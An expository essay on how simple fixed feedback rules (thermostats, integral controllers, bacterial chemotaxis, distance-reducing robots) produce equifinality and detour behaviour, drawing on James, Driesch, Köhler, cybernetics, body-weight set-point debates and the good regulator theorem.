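# Fixed Feedback Rules That Pass Equifinality and Detour Tests

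## What equifinality and detour tests were meant to show

Equifinality and detour tests are behavioural tests for goal pursuit. A system shows equifinality when it reaches the same end state from different starting states or by different paths. In a detour test, an experimenter puts a barrier between the system and the end state, so that the system must first move away from the end state or around the barrier to reach it. Psychologists, embryologists and philosophers have taken passing either test as a sign of purpose, or at least of something that mechanical causes alone cannot explain. But some very simple systems also pass. A thermostat brings a chilly room and a freezing one to the same temperature, bacteria collect around food from almost any starting point, and a robot with little more than a touch sensor can get round a wall.

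The contrast behind both tests appears in James (1918), *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook that the American psychologist William James first published in 1890. Iron filings near a magnet fly to it and stick, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never go around its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds some other way to reach her. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether it reaches the end "depends on accidents", whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path without limit.

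James made the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles from the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but if someone inverts a water-filled jar over the pail, the bubbles get stuck under the jar's closed top, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also swims up and meets the glass, but it then searches, goes back down and comes out under the rim.

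James's account already contains both tests. In the equifinality test, one changes the conditions and sees whether the end changes too. James thought that new conditions bring out a different end each time in inorganic matter, but that in intelligent agents they change the activity and not the end. In the detour test, one blocks the direct path and sees whether the system finds another. James made the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means his criterion for the presence of mind.

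James knew that a useful result did not rule out automatic mechanism, since digestion and plant growth produce useful results and most people explained them that way. Physiologists of his day therefore wanted to see the result survive a change in the machinery. When acid is put on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a trigger does not work like this, since the trigger for a shotgun's right barrel does not fire the left barrel when the right is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it.

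### Equifinality and the divided egg

The classic evidence for equifinality comes from embryos. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. This fit a theory he shared with August Weismann, that the egg's nucleus contains an intricate structure and each cell division divides it up until every cell has the piece that governs its own part of the body.

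Three years later Hans Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins. He shook embryos at the two-cell stage until one cell died or the two came apart. His account in the Gifford Archives' *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development* shows that he expected Roux's result. At first he seemed to have it, because the surviving cell divided exactly as half an embryo would and formed an open hemisphere. On the first evening, at about two hundred cells, the hemisphere's rim began to bend inward, and by morning a small, complete sphere was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected a half-organism the next day, perhaps with half a gut down one side. He found a whole one, normal except in size, which developed into a small, complete larva.

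He then varied the starting state in other ways. One cell out of the first four also gave a complete organism, and so did three of the four together. He pressed eggs between glass plates so that the first eight cells lay in a single sheet, where normally they form two rings of four. Every nucleus now had the wrong neighbours, and on Weismann's theory the outcome should have been chaos, yet the larvae were normal. He even fused two embryos and raised one giant from them. A quarter of an egg, a squashed egg and two eggs together all arrived at the same form. (The "same" form ignores size, which is a choice on the observer's part. Most claims of equifinality contain some choice of this kind.)

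The result had limits. Isolated cells of comb jellies develop into partial animals, much as the surviving cell did in Roux's frog experiment. When T. H. Morgan repeated that experiment, he got a half embryo if he left the surviving cell undisturbed and a whole one if he turned it over, apparently because turning let its contents rearrange.

Driesch became famous for the conclusion he drew, vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on something beyond physics and chemistry. Bolduc (2023), in *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*, recounts that in 1892 Driesch wrote that his result went beyond known mechanical phenomena but would probably fit into the mechanistic picture. He worked for some years on an explanation based on chemical signals between cells, and turned to vitalism only in 1899. He was impressed that the cells of such an embryo are interchangeable, that what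 a cell becomes depends on its position in the whole, and that the whole re-forms after a cut. He came to hold that a nonspatial agent, which he called entelechy, drives the organism to fulfil its purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, among other critics, complained that entelechy gave biology no new laws.

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an Austrian biologist and a founder of systems theory, accepted the phenomenon but not the agent. His reply was based on the difference between closed and open systems. *Ludwig von Bertalanffy*, a page of extracts from his work, includes his 1950 definition from *Science*, in which no material enters or leaves a closed system, while an open system imports and exports material, so its components change. In a closed mechanical system, the initial conditions largely determine the final state. Open systems may reach similar end states from different starting points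 and by different pathways, according to *General System Theory by Bertalanffy*, an overview from the International Society for the Systems Sciences.

A bathtub with the tap running and the plug out is an open system. The deeper the water, the faster it drains, so the level moves to the depth at which outflow matches inflow, whether the tub starts full or empty. A one-line equation captures why. Bertalanffy's point was that equifinality alone does not require a vital agent such as Driesch's entelechy, because ordinary physical systems have it. The bathtub does not explain how a sea-urchin embryo reaches the same end from different starting points, which is a much more intricate process, and Bolduc describes several major twentieth-century theories of development as attempts to answer Driesch's problem.

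### Detours, barriers and the U-shaped trap

The bathtub example has no obstacle, so it doesn't answer the Romeo example. The detour test took its experimental form at a research station on Tenerife, where the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees between 1913 and 1917. All the experiments in Kohler (1925), *The Mentality of Apes*, follow one plan: the experimenter blocks the direct path to an objective, leaves a roundabout way open, and lets the animal survey the whole situation. Köhler chose this plan because people start to speak of intelligence only when an animal goes round a blocked route, not when it takes the obvious direct one.

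Kohler's chimpanzees found plain barriers too easy to be informative, so he described other subjects first. He led a dog into a blind alley two metres long and put food down beyond the railing that closed the far end. The dog seemed to hesitate, then turned 180 degrees and ran out and round to the food in one smooth curve. A girl of fifteen months, in a similar alley, pushed towards the object on the other side, looked slowly around, laughed and trotted round the corner. But when Kohler dropped the food just outside a wire fence, right in front of the same dog's nose, the dog stayed where it was and kept pushing at the wire. He thought that the nearness and smell of the food had blocked the "idea" of the long way round.

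Hens did much worse. They rushed back and forth along the fence, and those that got around it mostly did so after zigzagging by chance to a spot where the rest of the route was nearly straight. None of the hens Köhler watched managed a detour that began by leading away from the food. He worried about accidental successes, since a lucky zigzag and a real solution can end in the same place. He relied on the form of the movement to tell them apart. A real solution is one continuous movement, often after a visible pause, while a lucky one is a series of separate starts and stops.

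He also refused to count obstacle avoidance as a detour. Frogs without a brain or midbrain still avoid obstacles, but this does not show that they would take a longer route around one to reach a goal. James gave a more impressive example from Friedrich Goltz, who removed only the frogs' cerebral hemispheres. When trapped under a glass bell, these frogs would often go back down and escape under the rim.

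Robotics has its own version of the blind alley, the U-shaped trap. The obstacle is a U with its open side facing the robot and its closed end between the robot and the goal. Suppose the robot always takes whichever step most reduces its distance to the goal, and stops if no step reduces it. The U has the dimensions of the child's alley, 2 m deep and 1.5 m wide, and the goal lies 1 m beyond the middle of the closed end. The robot drives in and stops against the middle of the closed end, 1 m from the goal. The wall blocks the way forward, and a step sideways or back would take the robot farther from the goal. To escape, it would have to go back to the mouth and around the tip of one arm, where its distance from the goal is √(0.75² + 3²), about 3.1 m. That is about three times its distance at the wall, and its rule doesn't allow even the first step back. Engineers call the place where it stops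 a local minimum, which here means a point closer to the goal than any the robot can reach in one step, though not the closest of all.

The robot still stops at the closed end if the goal is moved further away. This is one way a pure distance-reducer differs from Köhler's dog, which succeeded at the railing. But the shape of the obstacle matters. The same rule usually works around a round pillar if the robot can slide along surfaces, because each step around the curve brings it nearer to the goal. It can get stuck only at the point exactly opposite the goal. A flat wall with the goal straight behind it is enough to stop the robot, and James's filings are in this position behind their card. His bubbles under the jar are in an upside-down U-shaped trap.

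### Fixed rules, references and targets

Distance reduction is an example of a fixed feedback rule, which maps the current signal, perhaps with a short memory, to an action. The actions may vary a great deal as the signal varies, but the mapping does not change during the test, so the same signal (and the same recent past, if the rule has a memory) always leads to the same action. The rule that fails in the U-shaped trap is only one of many fixed rules, and others do better.

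When a system with a fixed feedback rule reliably reaches the same state, calling that state its goal can mean several things. It may be only an end state, the condition an observer sees the system reach, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and nothing in the marble or the bowl represents the bottom.

A reference, or set point, is the value a controller compares its measurement with. For example, the speed limiter in a delivery van compares the van's measured speed with a reference of 90 km/h and limits engine power when the van reaches that speed.

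An explicit target is a variable inside the system that can be changed to move the end state without changing the rule that uses it. In cruise control, it is the stored speed. When the driver raises it from 100 to 110, the car settles at 110 and the same rule still controls the throttle. Whether the van's limiter also has an explicit target depends on whether a mechanic can change the 90 and leave everything else in place, which nobody can tell by watching the van on the motorway.

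Demands on a system might change the value at which it holds a variable. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits this idea to early work on homeostasis, the way the body keeps its internal conditions steady.

### Persistence, plasticity and negative feedback

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers tried to turn James's contrast into a definition that would cover a falcon chasing its prey, a kidney and a heat-seeking missile, without assuming that any of them had intentions. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) traces the project through Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961. The biologist E. S. Russell had already described the pattern in 1945 as "the use of alternative means towards the same end".

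The project came to rely on two terms, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the end state from different starting points, and is closely related to equifinality. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the end state after a disturbance, which for Tugby is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating change. A falcon shows plasticity when it heads for its prey from any corner of a field, and persistence when it adjusts its flight because the prey moves or an obstacle appears. A detour test involves both, since the barrier is a disturbance and the way round it is an alternative path.

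Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that Nagel adopted another condition, "orthogonality", from Sommerhoff to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Others later objected to the definition, partly because of systems that seldom reach their goals.

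Persistence and plasticity describe a pattern. Before most of these books appeared, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had proposed a mechanism for it in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

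Their mechanism was negative feedback, in which a system is controlled by the margin of error between its present state and its goal. Signals from the goal restrain any output that would carry the system past it. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful because it works this way. A clock is orderly but does not move towards a final condition, and a gun can be used for a purpose but has none of its own. Some attacks do not need feedback once they are under way. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for signals from the prey to correct the movement.

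Feedback can also make errors worse. A light-seeking machine that badly overshoots a moving light gets a stronger correction the other way, overshoots again, and swings ever wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They also ranked systems by prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

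They proposed to use "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in machines and organisms alike. They classified both by the relation between input and output and deliberately left out internal structure. The amoeba's behaviour is teleological in this sense, although the amoeba makes no predictions and may have nothing inside it that represents the place where it ends up. James had taken reaching a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. If a simple fixed rule can produce that pattern and also get around a barrier, it is unclear what passing the two tests showed.

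## Thermostats and heaters: how one temperature is reached from any start

A heated room settles at one temperature for the same reason that a bathtub with the tap running settles at one depth: the warmer the room gets, the faster it loses heat. Let T be the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outside and P the power of the heater in watts. The room loses heat at a rate k(T − T_out), where k is the number of watts that leak out for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The heat that does not leak out warms the room, and C, the heat capacity, is the amount of heat it takes to warm the room by one degree. This gives the heat balance:

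C dT/dt = P − k(T − T_out)

The temperature stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at T = T_out + P/k. The starting temperature, T₀, does not appear there. It affects only the approach, during which the distance from the resting temperature T* shrinks by the same fraction every hour:

T(t) = T* + (T₀ − T*)e^(−kt/C)

A room with k = 100 W/°C and C = 1.8 million J/°C has a 1,500 W heater that is always on, and the outside air is at 5 °C. The room's resting temperature is 5 + 1,500/100 = 20 °C, and its difference from that temperature shrinks to about 37 per cent of its value every C/k = 18,000 seconds, or five hours. After five hours, a room that started at 5 °C has warmed to 14.5 °C and one that started at 35 °C has cooled to 25.5 °C. After fifteen hours, both are within 0.8 °C of 20 °C. If someone opens a window for ten minutes and then shuts it, the room returns to 20 °C. The room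 shows both plasticity and persistence even though the heater does not measure its temperature.

### One room, four devices

If the outside air falls from 5 to −5 °C and stays there, the room's final temperature depends on the device that heats it.

| Device | Room with 5 °C outside | Room with −5 °C outside | Average power at −5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant heater | 20 °C | 10 °C | 1,500 W |
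| Self-regulating heater | 20 °C | 18 °C | 2,300 W |
| On-off thermostat | cycles around 20 °C | cycles around 20 °C | 2,500 W |
| Integral controller | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2,500 W |

The constant heater adds 15 degrees to whatever the temperature is outside, so the room cools by the full ten degrees.

The self-regulating heater gives less power as the room warms. Some small heaters do this with a ceramic whose electrical resistance rises with temperature, which reduces the current. Suppose the heater's power is P = 9,500 − 400T watts, up to 23.75 °C, where it reaches zero. A real heater would follow a curve instead of a straight line. Setting this power equal to the heat loss gives 9,500 − 400T = 100(T − T_out), so T = 19 + 0.2T_out, which is 20 °C on the mild day and 18 °C on the cold one. At the same room temperature, the room would lose 1,000 W more on the cold day. For each degree the room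 cools, it loses 100 W less to the outside and gains 400 W more from the heater, so a fall of two degrees makes up the difference. The room also settles five times faster than with the constant heater, getting as close to its final temperature in one hour as it did in five.

An on-off thermostat compares the measured temperature with a reference, here 20 °C. Suppose it switches a 4,000 W heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. With 5 °C outside, the heater runs for about 12 minutes and stays off for 20. With −5 °C outside, it runs for about 20 minutes and stays off for 12. The average power rises from 1,500 to 2,500 W, but the room stays in the same one-degree band. This works only if the heater is strong enough. With −5 °C outside, a 2,000 W heater would never switch off, and the room would settle at 15 °C, just as it would with a constant heater of that power.

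An integral controller also measures the error, the difference between the reference and the room's temperature, but it uses the error to keep adjusting the power:

dP/dt = K(20 − T)

The power can stop changing only when T is exactly 20. So if the room settles at all, it settles at 20 °C, whatever the weather and however leaky the walls. The self-regulating heater cannot do this, because it gives extra power only while the room is colder than before. The integral controller can hold 2,500 W with no error at all, because its power level is a running total of past errors. That total is a memory, but the rule that updates it never changes, so this is still a fixed feedback rule. (Swimming bacteria use a version of it.)

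This exact correction is slow. In this room, the highest K that avoids overshooting is 5 watts per hour for each degree of error. If the outside air suddenly drops by ten degrees, the room cools to about 12.6 °C over the next ten hours before it starts to recover. Engineers usually add a second term that responds to the present error. With 400 W for each degree of error and K raised to 125, the room gets no colder than 18.5 °C, which it reaches after two hours, and is back at 19.9 °C by the tenth. All this assumes that the heater warms the room. If someone rewired it to cool, the same rule would drive the temperature further and further from 20 °C.

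### The reference in a lump of ceramic

Since 9,500 is 400 × 23.75, the law of the self-regulating heater has a second form:

P = 400(23.75 − T)

Written this way, the same law describes a proportional thermostat, a controller whose power is proportional to the error, with a reference of 23.75 °C.

Two closed boxes could both follow this law, one containing a piece of ceramic and the other a thermometer, a memory chip that stores the number 23.75, and a circuit that subtracts the measured temperature from that number and multiplies the result by 400. In any room, in any weather and from any starting temperature, the two boxes give the same power at every moment. Watching the room therefore cannot show which box has a reference. Someone has to open the boxes or interfere with a part. In the box with the chip, changing 23.75 to 25 moves the room from 20 to 21 °C on the mild day and leaves the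 400 unchanged. No part of the ceramic holds the number 23.75. It follows from the material's composition, and changing the composition would normally change the 400 too.

An observer who guessed the reference temperature from the room's behaviour would also be wrong. The room settles at 20 °C on the mild day and 18 °C on the cold one. It would settle at the reference, 23.75 °C, only if the outside air were also at 23.75 °C.

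Any straight-line law in which heating falls as temperature rises can be written as a proportional thermostat with a reference temperature. With 5 °C outside, for example, the constant heater and the leaky walls together supply the room with 1,500 − 100(T − 5) watts, which equals 100(20 − T). This looks like a thermostat with a reference of 20 °C, but no part of the system stores that number, and it drops to 10 °C when the outside temperature falls to −5 °C. The difference between a set point and a settling point therefore lies in the system's parts. A set point is a reference stored in the controller, while a settling point is where opposing influences balance.

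### Body weight: set point or settling point

Physiologists have argued over this difference for decades in the case of body weight. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimated that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules (MJ) of energy a year and gains half a kilogram. To gain that much, he needs to eat only 13.8 MJ more than he uses, or 0.27 per cent. Many people have concluded from this small mismatch that the body must contain a very precise control system.

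The set-point version of that idea goes back to a 1953 proposal by Kennedy. In this version, fat gives off a signal, the brain compares it with a target level, and any difference changes how much the person eats and how much energy they expend. The discovery of leptin in 1994 strongly supported the idea. Leptin is a hormone made mainly by fat cells, and it acts on brain areas involved in energy balance. People without a working leptin gene eat enormous amounts and become obese.

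In 1977 David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued that the data did not require a set point. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, supplied the equations that their paper left out. A constant stimulus to eat, of strength s, adds to body weight. Body weight sends back a signal of strength h per kilogram that reduces eating, and g converts the net result into weight. After a step up in the stimulus, the change in weight over time is:

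BW(t) = (s/h)(1 − e^(−ght))

This equation has the same form as the one for the room with the constant heater, with the stimulus s in place of the heater's power, h in place of the leak k, and g in place of 1/C. The weight levels off at s/h, so doubling the stimulus doubles the gain and doubling the feedback halves it. Geary distinguished the two models with a block diagram, in which a set point is an input to the system and a settling point is an output.

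Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, hold a lower weight than normal rats and return to it if experimenters force them away from it. Either a lower set point or stronger feedback, meaning a larger h, could explain both findings. Damage to a neighbouring area makes rats hold a higher weight, but they weigh the same as normal rats if their food is unpalatable enough. Wirtshafter and Davis could explain this by a smaller s, while the set-point model had no ready explanation. The two also used the point about the 23.75 °C reference. Under a constant challenge, a proportional controller settles away from its set point, and Geary asks why we should call a weight the set point if the animal does not weigh that much.

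Speakman and colleagues compare a settling point to the level of a lake, which rain fills and an outflow drains, much as in the bathtub. They describe a man of 70 kg who eats and expends 12 MJ a day. On a diet of 9 MJ he loses weight, and because a smaller body uses less energy, his expenditure falls until it reaches 9 MJ and the loss stops. When he goes back to 12 MJ, he regains the weight he lost. Nothing in his body registered its old level of fat in this example, though an observer might well think his body was defending that level.

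Their evidence against this passive model is the Minnesota Experiment, a wartime study of semi-starvation. Volunteers lost about a quarter of their weight and then levelled off, as expected with a settling point. But when the restriction ended, they overate and gained weight quickly, rather than drifting back to their old weight on their old diet. A later analysis found that the overeating depended partly on how much fat they had lost.

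This is good evidence that eating responds to the body's stores. It is weaker evidence for a set point, because Wirtshafter and Davis's model also has feedback on eating. In their equations the urge to eat is s minus h times the weight, so an underweight person overeats without any stored target. Geary lists Speakman and colleagues among the writers who have misunderstood the kind of control in the settling-point model. Leptin is also weaker evidence for a set point, because it could be the feedback signal in either model. The set-point model also requires something in the brain to compare the signal with, and according to Geary nobody had found it forty years on.

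One group of modellers used the simpler settling-point model for mice at most weights, but a set point with integral control at very low weights. Geary replied that feedback that strengthens at low weight would work instead. But he conceded that obese patients' difficulty in keeping weight off seems to fit a changed set point better than a settling point.

Speakman and colleagues object that if the set point for body weight shifts with marriage, social class or television, it is no longer "set" and explains little. *Fatness and fitness*, an evolutionary study of fat storage, argues that animals should have set points that adjust to current conditions, such as the food supply. A set point can move and still serve as a reference, as a thermostat's does when someone turns the dial. But the objection is strong when the only evidence that the set point moved is the weight change it is supposed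 to explain.

The dual intervention point model is a compromise in which active control takes over only above an upper limit or below a lower one. Between the limits there is little or no control and no target. A greenhouse works this way if a heater comes on at 5 °C and a vent opens at 30 °C. The two limits can work independently, which would fit the finding in *Is there evidence for a set point that regulates human body weight?* (Müller, Bosy-Westphal and Heymsfield, 2010) that the body resists weight loss more effectively than weight gain. A later review, *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, found no consensus on the three models.

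### Must a good regulator contain a model?

If every successful regulator had to contain a model, reliable success would be evidence that a system contains one. Conant and Ashby (1970) made a claim of this kind in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*. They wanted to show that model-building is necessary, rather than optional, for both engineers and brains.

In their setup, a system's state S and a regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. They call regulation successful when the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

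The room illustrates the proof. Suppose that the outside temperature is 5 °C on half of all days and −5 °C on the other half, and that the regulator can detect which it is and choose a power of 1,500, 2,500 or 3,500 W. On mild days it chooses 1,500 W and the room reaches 20 °C. On cold days it chooses at random, with equal probability, between 1,500 W, which gives 10 °C, and 2,500 W, which gives 20 °C. The outcome is 20 °C three-quarters of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Since 20 °C is already the more common outcome, shifting probability from 1,500 to 2,500 W lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when the regulator always chooses 2,500 W on cold days. In general, a regulator that chooses at random between responses with different outcomes cannot be optimal. Random choices between responses with the same outcome don't raise the entropy, and Conant and Ashby remove them by requiring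 the simplest regulator.

So their theorem is narrower than its title, as they acknowledge, because it allows regulators that are equally successful but needlessly complicated. The word "model" is also too strong. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a function of S can have the same value for every S, and it would be odd to call a regulator that always does the same thing a model of anything.

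The theorem does not depend on the target either. In the example, 2,500 W on mild days and 3,500 W on cold ones would hold the room at 30 °C every day, which also gives zero entropy. The same post includes a borrowed example of a thermostat that reliably drives a room to 350 °F, which would count as a good regulator by this measure. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, G, but they measure success by the entropy of Z, which does not depend on whether the outcomes are good.

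The regulator in this example measures the weather directly. An ordinary thermostat reacts only to the room, and Conant and Ashby considered such error-controlled regulation primitive because it corrects an error only after the error occurs. They illustrated the difference with a cow, whose brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. They thought much of their argument would also hold for error control, but in a weaker form.

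Control theorists have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. Under certain assumptions, a controller that fully cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. The integral controller is the simplest case. Outside air that drops to −5 °C and stays there is a constant disturbance, so its rate of change is zero. Once the error is gone, the controller's power follows the same law, dP/dt = 0, and stays at the level that offsets the cold. Although the controller has no outdoor thermometer, its power at rest is P = 100(20 − T_out), so anyone who reads 1,500 W on it can work out that it is 5 °C outside, and 2,500 W means −5 °C.

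If the outside temperature falls steadily by 1 °C an hour, the controller with K = 125 lags and holds the room at 19.2 °C for as long as the fall continues. Removing that 0.8 °C gap takes a second integrator, which lets the controller produce a steadily growing signal with no error. Cancelling the daily cycle of warm and cold takes an oscillator with a 24-hour period. In each case, the controller's parts match the pattern of the disturbance. The 20 °C target is a separate number that enters the controller through the error.

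In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind one version of the principle. The environment that causes the disturbances runs by itself, and the controller's goal is a set of target states. From every start, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there. Once there, the controller runs without reacting to the thing it controls. Under these conditions the controller models the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it models only the environment, they must also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption they find hard to motivate.

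The internal model principle assumes that the controller stops reacting, but many working controllers do not. Baltieri and colleagues mention one that uses error feedback to stay within a margin around its reference despite noise. The on-off thermostat is another, because it has to keep switching to hold the room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The principle does not apply to the thermostat, even though the thermostat regulates the room well enough for most purposes.

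Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what "model" means. An observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of device state and environment state that count as success, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The device is a good regulator if some combinations in the good set form a group that the system never leaves once inside. For each device state, the observer calls the environment states paired with it in that group the device's belief. They proved that these "beliefs" change consistently with the device's actions and sensor readings, as a careful reasoner's would, exactly when the system never leaves the group.

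Such a belief can be almost empty. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one belief, which never changes. The constant heater in steady weather is a doorstop in this sense. The on-off thermostat's belief is little more informative, because the room may be anywhere in its one-degree band whether the heater is on or off. The integral controller's belief is more specific, because once the room has settled, its power corresponds to one particular outside temperature. Virgo and colleagues accept that there may be little point in taking the doorstop's model seriously, and they do not think their theorem requires designers to start by building a model.

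They also say explicitly that the observer supplies the goal. The good set is not a physical property of the device, and another observer could choose a different one. The thermostat that cycles around 20 °C is an equally good regulator for "between 19 and 25 °C" and for "above freezing".

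## Bacterial chemotaxis: how a random swimmer reaches the source

Unlike a thermostat, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has to travel to reach its end state, and it cannot steer. If the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises steadily from one side of a dish to the other, the cells gather on the side with the higher concentration, wherever they started. Biologists call this movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

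### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (µm) long. It swims with several flagella, thin helical filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. While all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, turning on the spot. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* gives typical values of 20 µm per second for the speed, one second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble. The direction after a tumble is close to random but still depends somewhat on the direction before it.

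Without a gradient, this produces a random walk. In an hour the cell swims about 65 mm, but along any given line it typically ends up only about 1 mm from where it began.

A gradient changes how long a cell's runs last, but the cell never chooses their direction. Suppose a cell can only swim up or down the gradient and is equally likely to go either way after each tumble, but its upward runs last 1.05 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.95. It gains 21 µm on an average upward run and loses 19 µm on an average downward one, so it drifts up the gradient at about 1 µm per second and covers a millimetre in about 17 minutes.

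### From receptor to motor

The cell's receptors sit in its membrane, mostly in large clusters, and are attached to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). CheA attaches phosphate to the protein CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, and clockwise turning makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal dies away within a fraction of a second unless CheA renews it. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run continues.

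This fast pathway would not be enough by itself. It responds to how much attractant there is, so in a rich solution the cell would hardly ever tumble, whichever way it was going. A slower process corrects for this. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, making them more active at any given concentration of attractant. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, mainly from active receptors. When the concentration rises, the receptors become less active, so CheB removes methyl groups more slowly than CheR adds them. Methyl groups then build up until receptor activity returns to its original level.

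In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) timed both processes. They held cells still in a small flow chamber, raised or lowered the aspartate concentration in small steps, and used fluorescent labels to follow the kinase's activity in single cells. The activity changed quickly after each step and then recovered with a time constant of about 7.4 seconds.

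The methylation level therefore reflects the concentration over the past several seconds, while the attractant bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration. The kinase responds to the difference. Mattingly and colleagues describe this response as a weighted sum of past concentrations, in which the most recent moments and the preceding seconds have weights of opposite sign. The weights sum to zero, so a constant concentration, however high, produces no lasting response.

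Suppose the aspartate concentration rises from 100 to 200 micromolar (µM) over one millimetre. A one-second run straight up the gradient from the low end raises the concentration around the cell by 2 µM, or 2 per cent. At any moment, the concentration differs by only about 0.2 per cent between the two ends of the cell. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that a cell this small cannot measure such a difference reliably before random buffeting by the water turns it. It has to compare concentrations over time instead.

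None of this gives the cell a record of where it is. The same concentration may occur in many places, and half a minute after the cell leaves one of them, the visit has almost no remaining effect on its methylation level.

### Exact adaptation as integral control

Biologists call this return to the earlier activity "adaptation." According to *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, the tumbling rate seems to change after a stimulus and then return to its baseline in all the chemotaxis networks biologists have studied. In *E. coli*, the return is nearly exact for aspartate over a wide range of concentrations, which is surprising because the process depends on enzymes whose amounts vary from cell to cell. One possible explanation was that evolution had tuned the reaction rates to match one another precisely.

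In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed that fine tuning was unnecessary. In a simplified form of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate V_R, whatever the receptors are doing, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate V_B times the activity A. The methylation level m then changes as

dm/dt = V_R − V_B A = V_B(V_R/V_B − A)

This is the integral control law that held the room at 20 °C, with methylation in place of the heater's power and kinase activity in place of the temperature. Kinase activity therefore returns to V_R/V_B at every attractant concentration, just as the room returned to 20 °C in any weather.

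Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea in 1999 by changing the amounts of chemotaxis proteins in cells, raising CheR to as much as about fifty times its normal level. The baseline tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed greatly, but the cells still returned to their own baseline. This follows from the equation, because more CheR raises V_R, which changes the resting activity but not how exactly the cells return to it. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues pointed out that Barkai and Leibler's scheme is integral control, and argued that any system that adapts exactly despite large variations in its parts must contain some form of it.

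A receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, and once these are full, its activity can no longer fully return to its earlier level. The thermostat failed on the cold day because its 2,000 W heater had also reached its limit.

*E. coli* has something that works like a reference for the activity of a kinase, and through that for how often the cell tumbles. It is a ratio of two reaction rates, and Alon's team moved it by changing the amount of one enzyme. Chemotaxis depends on the delay in reaching this reference. If methylation kept up perfectly with the concentration, runs in every direction would have the same average length and the cells would not drift.

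### Where the cells end up

In the early 1970s Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel described a whole population of such cells with one equation. Let b be the density of cells at a point, c the concentration of attractant, D the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the cells spread at random, and χ (chi) their chemotactic sensitivity, which measures how strongly they drift up a gradient. Along a channel in the x direction, the flux of cells is

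J = −D db/dx + χb dc/dx

The first term is random spreading from crowded places to empty ones, and the second is the drift. In a channel with closed ends the cells eventually settle into a steady pattern in which the two cancel everywhere. Setting J to zero and dividing by b gives

(1/b) db/dx = (χ/D) dc/dx

b = b₀ exp(∫(χ/D) dc)

where the integral runs from the concentration at some chosen point, at which the density is b₀, to the concentration at the point of interest. As with the heated room, the starting state has dropped out. The total number of cells fixes b₀, and it makes no difference whether they began at the poor end, at the rich end or spread evenly.

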